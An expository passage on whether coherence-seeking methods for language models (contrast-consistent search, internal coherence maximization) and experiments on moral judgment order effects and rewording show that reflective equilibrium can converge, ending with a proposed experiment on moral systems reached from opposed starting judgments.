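Burns and colleagues tried this on six models and ten collections of questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the collections. The probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for probes fitted with the right answers. When a string of wrong answers preceded each question, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but its probe's accuracy did not fall.

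Both penalties treat p⁺ and p⁻ alike. Suppose a probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the "No" version 0.1. The consistency penalty is zero and the confidence penalty is 0.01. If we swap the two numbers, "No" becomes the likely answer, but the penalties stay the same. Swapping them for every question at once reverses all the probe's answers without changing its score. Burns and colleagues were aware of this, and in their evaluation they counted whichever of the two readings was more accurate.

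They also mention that conjunctions could in principle identify the right reading. "Cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" is false because its second half is false. In the inverted picture, a sentence with "and" would count as true whenever at least one of its halves did, which is how "or" behaves. Additional logical constraints can therefore exclude the inverted picture, but the right reading has many other rivals.

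### Arbitrary answers that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any set of answers can meet the two conditions perfectly. If p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 for any chosen group of questions, such as those with an even number of letters, and the reverse holds for the rest, both penalties are zero for every question, which is the lowest possible value. With ten questions, 2¹⁰ or 1,024 sets of answers share this lowest penalty, and only one of them is entirely correct. A second proof, which uses a slightly corrected penalty, shows that for any imperfect probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same penalty.

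This is an exact case of opposed systems that consistency cannot distinguish. But the coherence involved is much weaker than what moral philosophers have in mind, because each answer only has to be consistent with the answer to its negation, and no answer supports any other. The proofs also don't show that the search would find an arbitrary probe. A simple probe can use only patterns already present in the activations, and the truth might have been the most prominent of these.

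Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, the probes were good at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 per cent, and many of them perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

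In another test, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again assigned at random, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than representing Alice's opinion as such.

In a subtler version, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except about companies, where she was always wrong because she disliked capitalism. It did not include her answer about the new text. Almost half of the probes gave the answer Alice would have given about companies and were accurate about everything else. The others gave the right answer about companies too. The two kinds of probe differed only in the random numbers that started the search. Alice resembles the believer in natural slavery, who agrees with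 us on most questions and justifies the exception with a principle.

The consistency requirement seems to have contributed little even when the method succeeded. Farquhar and colleagues found that the method's predictions were similar to those of principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, without requiring consistency. Both appear to find the most prominent feature left in the activations once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out, that feature need not be knowledge.

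Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter tests of consistency would solve the problem. A model predicts internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and these beliefs will mostly be consistent too. The test with conjunctions would rule out the inverted picture of the world but not the picture held by an intelligent partisan.

### Answers that predict each other

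Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a richer kind of coherence. Their method, internal coherence maximization, starts with a *pretrained* model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. It looks for a set of labels, such as "true" and "false", that maximizes

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions).

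Here xᵢ is an example and yᵢ its label. The sum measures *mutual predictability*, how confidently the model can predict each label from all the others. The second term enforces *logical consistency* through simple rules; for example, two different answers to the same arithmetic problem cannot both be right. The number α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the rules, the method can score well by giving every example the same label, because the labels are then perfectly predictable. It almost always did this when the task was to compare two responses.

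Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposite statements. The first pair is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the reverse. The second is that hacking the tests for a program is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The rules require one statement in each pair to be labeled true. We can satisfy them by approving of honesty and correct code, or by approving of lying and hacking. The second choice is as consistent as the first, and it also has a principle behind it. The first scores higher only because a pretrained model assigns it a higher probability.

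Finding the best set of labels is impractical for thousands of examples, so the method searches step by step. It starts by giving about eight examples random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score. It may also keep a change that lowers the score, particularly early in the search, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

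Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the resulting labels and tested them on new examples. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent. The comparison labels came from an answer key, except for the helpfulness task, where they came from one person per example.

| Task | Internal coherence maximization | Comparison labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
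| Is this answer true? (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | not reported |

People who tried the last task were right only about 60 per cent of the time, so the method can bring out abilities that human labels would miss. In the third task, "accuracy" means only agreement with the majority of four people, because helpfulness has no other answer key.

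On the questions about misconceptions, the method's accuracy also fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong. This gives a defender of reflective equilibrium little evidence that coherence can bring opposed starting points together, because the starting points converged only through having so little influence. The method began with about eight labels out of some 2,500, could change them later, and was not rewarded for keeping them. Starting points would have similarly little influence in Beisbart and colleagues' model if faithfulness had no weight. When Wen and colleagues instead gave every example a random label at the start, the search often got stuck in a poor solution.

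Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the method should fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked a model which of two poems was better. This person's judgments are perfectly consistent and follow from a principle that can be stated in a few words. The method did no better than guessing, because what a pretrained model has learned about good poems has nothing to do with the sun. They conclude that the method can bring out only concepts that are *salient* to the model. It would therefore also fail to bring out a moral reformer's principle if hardly anyone had written about it, whether or not the principle was right.

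### How much of the success is due to coherence

Other methods that aren't given the right answers have also done well. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, had models answer many questions jointly instead of one at a time. According to EPFL, their Swiss university, this often performs as well as methods that are given the right answers.

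Some of the gain may have little to do with coherence. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues repeated Wen and colleagues' tests with simpler methods. They report that one method, showing the model examples with random labels before each question, closed between 53 and 93 per cent of the gap between the model's unaided accuracy and its accuracy after seeing many correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so the examples presumably helped by showing the model what sort of task it was doing.

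Another simple method repeatedly feeds a model's own answers back to it as examples and has it answer again. Anthropic reports that the resulting labels are often about as accurate as those from internal coherence maximization. Canavan and colleagues found that correct labels gave better results than methods without labels when they used about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000. They suggest that training on this scale teaches a model new things, while the methods without labels mostly bring out what it has already learned. They also warn that such methods may fail where people hold beliefs that are consistent, salient and wrong.

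*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports a failure on political statements, a subject close to moral disagreement. In one test, each statement was labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked which way a statement leaned, the methods' answers followed political leaning, as they should. But when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, the answers of every method but one still matched political leaning better than correctness. The paper's explanation is that the methods follow whichever feature is most salient, which here was political leaning. If a model sorted moral judgments in the same way, it might present a party's platform as ethics. Researchers could detect the mistake with political statements because they had separate labels for factual correctness.

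### Coherence as the probability of a whole set of answers

Qiu and colleagues explain why these methods work using their measure of coherence, which is the probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers. The logarithm of this probability is the sum of the log probabilities of each answer given the ones before it. They present maximizing this quantity as a version of reflective equilibrium that can run on real language models, whereas philosophers have simulated small models of it.

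In one of their examples, 30 per cent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Of the rest, half put mustard on burgers and half put something else, and half of each group dip their fries in ketchup. Mustard is then more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries, each at 35 per cent. But mustard and ketchup have a joint probability of only 0.175, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers.

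Defined in this way, coherence can come apart from what philosophers mean by the word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has learned how often people combine two views about aid:

| | Ordinary spending is permissible | Ordinary spending is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Distance is irrelevant | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Distance matters | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The most coherent pair, by Qiu and colleagues' definition, is that distance is irrelevant and ordinary spending is permissible. The example of the child in the pond calls this combination into question. A model that reasons well might recognise the difficulty and lower the pair's probability, and Qiu and colleagues expect stronger reasoning to expose hidden incoherence. But people disagree about whether the pair is incoherent, since someone may find another difference between the two cases. If we excluded it, the nearness system would beat the demanding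 system by 0.25 to 0.20, only because more people in this imaginary population hold it.

A model's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before it sees any answers for the task. Qiu and colleagues' guarantee applies to a learner that is given some right answers and looks for a complete set that matches them and is coherent under the prior. It gives a minimum accuracy that the learner will almost certainly reach, and this minimum is highest when the prior is closest to the process that produces the right answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest available approximation to that process because it has learned from the largest sample.

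They acknowledge that this result concerns the worst case, and that a method with the best guaranteed minimum performance may still do worse than others on typical problems. They also acknowledge that they have not compared the method directly with rival methods, and that coherence may lead to a false set of answers unless the true set is more probable under the prior than an average set.

In one of Qiu and colleagues' small experiments, a model with a billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school maths problems in light of one another. Its accuracy on 200 other problems rose from about 30 per cent to between 38 and 40 per cent. The model's developer reports 44.4 per cent under different test conditions, so the procedure may have recovered an ability the model already had. In early runs the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow range, apparently because the procedure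 had found answers that were coherent but poor. Basing about half of the new answers on first-round answers instead of the latest ones reduced this collapse.

A second experiment used a very small model to judge advanced maths solutions by GPT-5, some honest and some deliberately wrong but convincing. The small model assigned higher probability to the wrong solutions when it judged each one alone, but the honest ones gained more probability when it considered them alongside solutions to related problems. Qiu and colleagues infer that being plausible across many related contexts together amounts to being truthful. That may be nearly right in mathematics, where one false step conflicts with countless true ones. A set of wrong solutions designed to agree with one another would be a harder test, and the two systems of aid are much more like such a set.

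In a third experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve questions about science and four from people in distress, then revised all sixteen answers in light of one another for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers took on the tone of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues chose this case because it showed the effect most clearly, and two other versions gave less consistent results. Still, in this case, making the answers coherent did not preserve the tone that most of them had at the start.

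### What the prior is evidence of

In all these tests, many sets of answers are consistent, and the prior largely determines which one results. When the result is accurate, it is because the prior favours accurate answers. For arithmetic, it is easy to explain why the prior does so. Most people who write out sums get them right, and those who get them wrong make different mistakes from one another, so a model that learns to predict their writing also learns a good deal about addition.

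The questions about misconceptions give more hope for ethics. Many people believe these myths, yet internal coherence maximization answered about 91 per cent of the questions correctly. A likely reason is that people also write corrections, and a model can learn how explaining a myth differs from repeating it. An optimist could argue that the same holds for morality, because pretraining data include centuries of moral criticism as well as the prejudices it attacked. A model's prior may therefore reflect the outcome of people's arguments and not just the number of people on each side.

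That is possible, but we know the 91 per cent figure only because somebody had the right answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies the method to ethics, and argues that doing without human labels reduces dependence on potentially biased ones. But the model can still pick up the biases of the people who wrote its pretraining data, and these may be harder to find. If the resulting judgments match a set of human moral judgments, we learn that the prior captures what those people think. To treat the match as evidence of moral truth, we would also need a reason to believe that what people write about morality tends to be true, which is Brandt's demand applied to a much larger group.

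Qiu and colleagues claim, on historical grounds, that incoherence with new observations has almost always exposed mistaken ideologies, including the moral defence of slavery. Their example of such an observation is the idea of universal human rights. But that idea is a moral claim, and a defender of slavery could restore coherence by denying that the rights were universal, as many did. Whether coherence favours universal rights or slavery depends on which has more support from the rest of the prior. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that whether a prior and the available evidence single out one best equilibrium is still an open question.

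They also point out that users can choose a prior for other purposes, such as making a model's behaviour easier to understand or closer to particular values. This makes the method more useful, but two developers with opposed values could each choose a prior to suit them and report that their own model had found the most coherent answers. This is not a problem for someone who only wants to describe a community's moral outlook, since a model trained on the community's writing would be good evidence of that outlook.

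Researchers could train models on separate bodies of text, perhaps from different centuries or from societies with little contact, and maximize the coherence of each model's answers. The models should all give much the same answers about arithmetic. If they disagreed about aid in the same way as the people who wrote the texts, maximizing coherence would probably just reproduce the writers' views. If the models agreed about aid when the writers had mostly disagreed, imitation alone would not easily explain the agreement.

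## People and language models started from opposite moral judgments

The simulated agents that reached different equilibria followed rules their designers had written. People and language models may behave differently, and experiments have partly tested whether they do. Researchers can't change a person's upbringing, but they can choose which moral case he considers first, or convince him that he holds a view he has just rejected. Language models are easier to study because researchers can restart the same model from a different judgment as often as they like.

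### Philosophers who met the same cases in a different order

Early studies of moral thought experiments mostly tested people without philosophical training, and some philosophers replied that experts would do better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the expertise defence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested it by showing professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same cases in different orders. The cases included versions of the bridge and switch cases from the trolley example, here called Push and Switch. Order affected the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts.

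Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming someone as a side effect. The doctrine would explain why pushing the man is worse than diverting the boxcar. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62 per cent of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, influenced answers in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. Among people with a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics, they were 62 and 29 per cent.

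Schwitzgebel's explanation is that people who see Push first judge it bad and then judge Switch to be similarly bad. People who see Switch first accept it but still reject Push, and they can use the doctrine to explain the difference. He concludes that in cases like these, philosophical skill is largely skill in finding principles to rationalize judgments that have other causes.

One reader, Jeremy Pierce, objected that looking for a principle behind one's judgments about cases might be the right way to do ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found this way may even be true, but he worries about how easily it changes with the order of the cases, which the philosophers themselves would not accept as a reason. Rawls's method has no obvious defence against this, since a philosopher can't discount the influence of order if she doesn't know about it.

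Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the experiment with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed Push or a similar case in which the man falls through a trapdoor. Participants gave Push and Switch the same rating 24 per cent of the time when Switch came first and 45 per cent of the time when Push did.

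Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but there was no sign that the order of the cases affected them less. Order also affected ethics specialists no less than other participants. The specialists rated the two cases equally 26 per cent of the time when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second.

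Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) argue that order changes only judgments about acts that people normally accept, and only right after a case in which they reject the act. The 2015 results roughly fit this pattern, since ratings of Switch moved by a full point and ratings of Push by only 0.3. A defender of reflective equilibrium might welcome this pattern, because someone who sees that diverting the boxcar resembles pushing the man, and revises whichever judgment she holds less firmly, is doing what Rawls recommends. People who saw Switch first might also have revised their judgment of it if they had been asked again after Push.

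The question about double effect is a better test, because everyone answered it after seeing all the cases. But the order effect on that principle did not reappear in 2015. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 59 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62 per cent of the others. This small difference was in the opposite direction from the original effect and well within chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original without already knowing of such research, too few for a proper comparison. There is therefore strong evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts on cases, but only mixed evidence that it changes their principles.

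In 2015, a random choice between two examples did affect how some philosophers judged a general principle. Those who had read about the trapdoor were more likely than those who had read about the push to say that harming someone face to face is morally *better* than harming him less personally (32 against 22 per cent).

Philosophers' published work offers a rough check on whether such effects last. Schwitzgebel says that he and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong link between the order in which an author presents the cases and the view the author defends. This is somewhat reassuring, though the comparison would miss an accident that affected everyone. Mike Otsuka, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, suggests that philosophers may accept turning the trolley onto a looping track only because they first met that case alongside the ordinary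 switch. When he taught undergraduates the footbridge case followed by a looping case of his own, most of those who gave an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one person in either case.

### People who defended the opposite of what they had marked

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to make people appear to have endorsed moral views opposed to their own. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues like government surveillance of e-mail. When a participant turned back to the first page to discuss her answers, a slip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of some statements. Her ratings were unchanged, so if she had agreed that surveillance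 ought to be forbidden, she now appeared to have agreed that it ought to be permitted.

Each participant discussed two reversed statements, and 69 per cent accepted at least one of them as their own view. Three raters read the transcripts without knowing the original answers. By their unanimous judgment, 53 per cent of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals. Participants noticed reversals of extreme ratings more easily, but they still missed nearly a third when the original rating was a 1 or a 9.

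Some participants may have noticed the change and gone along with it out of politeness. Hall and colleagues tried to guard against this by making corrections easy and asking several times afterwards whether anything had seemed odd. They report that the people who had missed the change seemed surprised to learn of it.

The experiment shows that a person can easily be led to give reasons for a moral view and regard them as her own. Her ability to defend a judgment fluently is therefore weak evidence that it is a considered judgment in Rawls's sense. But the participants defended one statement at a time, and nobody asked them to reconcile the reversed statement with their other answers. Some might have noticed the reversal if they had tried. Hall and colleagues also told everyone about the trick at the end, so they could not test whether the new views would have lasted.

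### Whether a model's moral answers survive rewording

Language models can start from opposite moral judgments without a trick with glue. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. They rewrote each post in several ways that kept the underlying conflict, and asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B for a verdict. On a smaller set of posts, they also changed how they asked for the verdict.

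| What van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (they asked again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| A short remark that might sway the model | 10.8% |
| The point of view from which the post tells the story | 24.3% |
| The order of the answer, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The place of the instructions, in a separate system message | 22.5% |
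| The instructions, leaving only the story | 55.0% |

Small edits made no more difference than asking the same question again. Changing the point of view made much more difference, as did asking for the explanation first, though the last three figures come from only 100 posts. The final figure also depends on how another model interpreted free-form advice, which often gave no verdict.

In one post, a man described trying to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea, and ended by asking whether he was in the wrong. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three models blamed him.

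Some verdicts were much more stable than others. When a model had blamed only the other person in the quarrel, its verdict changed in about 9 per cent of the rewritten versions, compared with 54 per cent when it had blamed nobody. Verdicts also tended to change on posts where a model had given different verdicts over repeated runs. If researchers applied Rawls's requirement of confidence by keeping only the judgments that stayed the same when a post was reworded, they would have fewer and less controversial judgments, and the ones that start moral disputes might be among the first they discarded.

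According to *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), wording that emphasizes a particular moral value shifts models' judgments differently in different languages.

Assigning a model a character or doctrine is a more deliberate way to change its starting point. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite earlier work in which an assigned persona changed or even reversed a model's moral judgments. They also cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which models took both sides in nearly half of such quarrels when given opposite framings of them. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tests models on trolley dilemmas under ten framings, including egoism, altruism and a default with no doctrine. This design measures how far an instruction changes the models' verdicts, but not whether a model would keep the doctrine if it were free to give it up.

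It also doesn't show whether the model can follow the doctrine consistently. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested this with three fairly small models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For each moral scenario, a model answered three related questions from the standpoint of duty-based ethics, utilitarianism or virtue ethics. The researchers translated the answers into formal logic, with help from AI agents and human annotators, and checked each pair of answers for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78 per cent, depending on the doctrine and the scenario.

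The highest figure is not typical, and some of the contradictions may be harmless. The three questions raised slightly different moral tensions, and a utilitarian can consistently recommend lying in one situation and honesty in another if the consequences differ. Larger models may also do better. Still, an AI that contradicts itself while applying one doctrine to one scenario is far less systematic than the worry about rival equilibria requires.

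Such a model could still give *people* opposed starting points. Nokhiz and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT's inconsistent advice on trolley-type dilemmas shifted users' judgments more than they realized. Two people who asked the same model might then start reflecting from different moral judgments.

### Stated principles and actual choices

We should be able to use a finished moral system to predict its owner's judgment of the next case. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compares the values that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet said they prioritized with the values implied by their choices in dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude, where 1 means identical and −1 means exactly reversed. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked directly and first in their choices. For a short list of values, correlations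 this weak suggest that the stated rankings predicted very little about the models' choices, not that the models did the opposite of what they claimed.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because someone can think that privacy usually matters less than honesty and still protect it in a dilemma where the threat to privacy is severe. But other studies have also found a gap between models' stated values and their choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists several, as well as one in which the models' values looked coherent only when questions were asked in certain ways.

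The models' choices were more consistent than their stated values. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, Claude scored 0.762 for its choices and 0.550 for its stated values, and GPT-4o scored 0.692 and 0.629. Brophy treats a model's behaviour, rather than its statements about ethics, as the counterpart of moral principles, so he thinks researchers should infer a model's moral system from its choices. That might describe the model better. But a person in reflective equilibrium knows which principles she has settled on, so a model that misdescribes the pattern in its own choices has not adjusted that pattern in the light of reflection.

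### Arguing for a side and revising a view

A model that defends a judgment on request has not reached an equilibrium, because it was never free to give the judgment up. To reach one, it would also have to apply its final principles to new cases, including those where the principles give an unwelcome answer. Hall and colleagues' participants defended their supposed views very well, but nobody asked them to revise those views or apply them to new cases. Most experiments on language models also omit these steps.

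Models may not argue equally well for both sides. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports that models are more persuasive when they defend the side that matches their prior view. If an AI built a better system for the demanding side than for the nearness side, that could be because its training had already inclined it towards the demanding side.

There is less evidence about reflection. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave a sample of their dilemmas to four models that reason at length before answering. Asking in different ways still changed 19.4 per cent of the verdicts, only slightly less than for the other models. They also looked for places where three of these models checked or reconsidered a conclusion. On dilemmas where the models did this however they were asked, the verdicts agreed 37.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent on dilemmas where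 they never did. Different models tended to check their conclusions on the same dilemmas, so the difficulty of those dilemmas probably caused both the checking and the disagreement, and the result doesn't show that checking makes models less stable.

A language model may also stick to its starting point for a poor reason. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a language model that could see its earlier answer was biased towards keeping it. The bias largely disappeared when the researchers told the model that the answer came from a different model. The experiment was not about ethics, but it is relevant to Beisbart and colleagues' formal model, which includes a term for faithfulness to one's starting commitments. The language model's faithfulness to an answer depended largely on whether it took the answer to be its own.

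Discussion between models might bring opposed views together, or it might lead one model to defer to the other. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva list deliberation among the things that can change a model's moral judgments. But a judgment can change without moving closer to the opposing one, and there seems to be little evidence on whether models that start from opposed moral judgments come to agree for good reasons.

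### A direct test

No one appears to have published an experiment that starts the same model from opposed moral judgments, lets it revise them freely and compares the resulting moral systems. Such an experiment is possible with existing methods.

The researchers could begin with sixty judgments about aid. Forty would be judgments that nearly everyone accepts, like the one about the child in the pond, and the demanding system and the nearness system would disagree on the other twenty. One starting set would contain the demanding side's answers to those twenty, and the other would contain the nearness side's. The two sets should match in length, tone, apparent confidence and number of general judgments, because the results on rewording suggest that any of these could affect the outcome. The researchers should repeat this for several other disputes, such as euthanasia and eating animals, in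 case aid is unusual.

They would also have to get the model to treat the judgments as its own. If simply instructed to assume them, the model is likely to act as an advocate. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a version of Hall and colleagues' trick for language models, in which a model chooses between two responses and the experimenter then thanks it for choosing the other one. The researchers could misreport moral judgments in the same way. In a second condition, they could attribute the same judgments to another model, to see how much the feeling of ownership, or whatever corresponds to it in a model, keeps the model from revising them. Training separate copies of the model on the two sets of judgments would cost more, but the copies would have no instruction to obey.

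In the main condition, the model would go through the judgments in random order, propose principles, and be free to revise any judgment or principle until two rounds passed without a change. When it compares two cases, it should see them in both orders, as in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), because models tend to favour an option because of where it appears. In some comparison runs, the model would have to defend the starting set no matter what, and in others it would begin with no starting set.

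Each run would end with a written list of principles and the model's verdicts on 100 new cases. A fresh copy of the model, given only the principles, would then judge the same cases, as would another fresh copy given no principles. Suppose the copy with the principles matched the original verdicts 85 per cent of the time, and the copy without them matched 83 per cent of the time. The principles would then have barely raised the agreement, which would have come almost entirely from the training that all the copies share.

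Scoring can be only partly blind, because anyone who reads a system's principles will see which side it favours, even without knowing which model produced it or under what condition. A program can count the judgments that each system fits and measure the system's length by a rule fixed beforehand. People from both sides of the dispute can then look for contradictions and for clauses added only to rescue a principle.

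The experiment would need perhaps twenty runs from each starting set, on models from several developers. Without the repetitions, it would be easy to mistake ordinary instability for a difference between starting points. The invented figures below show how often two finished systems might disagree on the new cases:

| Possible result | Two runs from the same start | Two runs from opposed starts |
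|---|---|---|
| The starting point decides | 10% | 45% |
| Opposed starts converge | 10% | 12% |
| The model is unstable | 42% | 45% |

The first result would support the worry if the systems from both sides scored about equally well and the written principles predicted the new verdicts. The model should also have given up more of its starting judgments in these runs than in those where it had to defend them. If it didn't, it was probably acting as an advocate in both.

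Convergence would weaken the worry, but only once the results have been compared with the runs that had no starting set. If every run ended with the model's default views, the starting judgments may have been too weak to override its training, as the random initial labels were in the tests on checkable questions. Convergence would weaken the worry more if models with different default views reached the same system, or if that system differed from all of their default views.

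If the model were as unstable as in the last row, we could not learn from the experiment how many equilibria there are, because the model would not have reached any. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results make this a real possibility for difficult cases. Such instability would be evidence against the claim that present models systematize well enough to create the problem, though a later model might.

The result might also be lopsided. Suppose that 17 of the 20 runs that started from the nearness side ended in the demanding system, and only one run moved in the opposite direction. The two starting points would then not be equally easy to make coherent for that model, contrary to the second premise of the argument about AI. Before drawing any conclusion about aid, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with models that favour nearness by default. If runs with those models moved from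 the demanding side to the nearness side just as often, the first result would have reflected the model's training. If they also moved towards the demanding system, its opponents would have to explain why this happened in models with opposite defaults.
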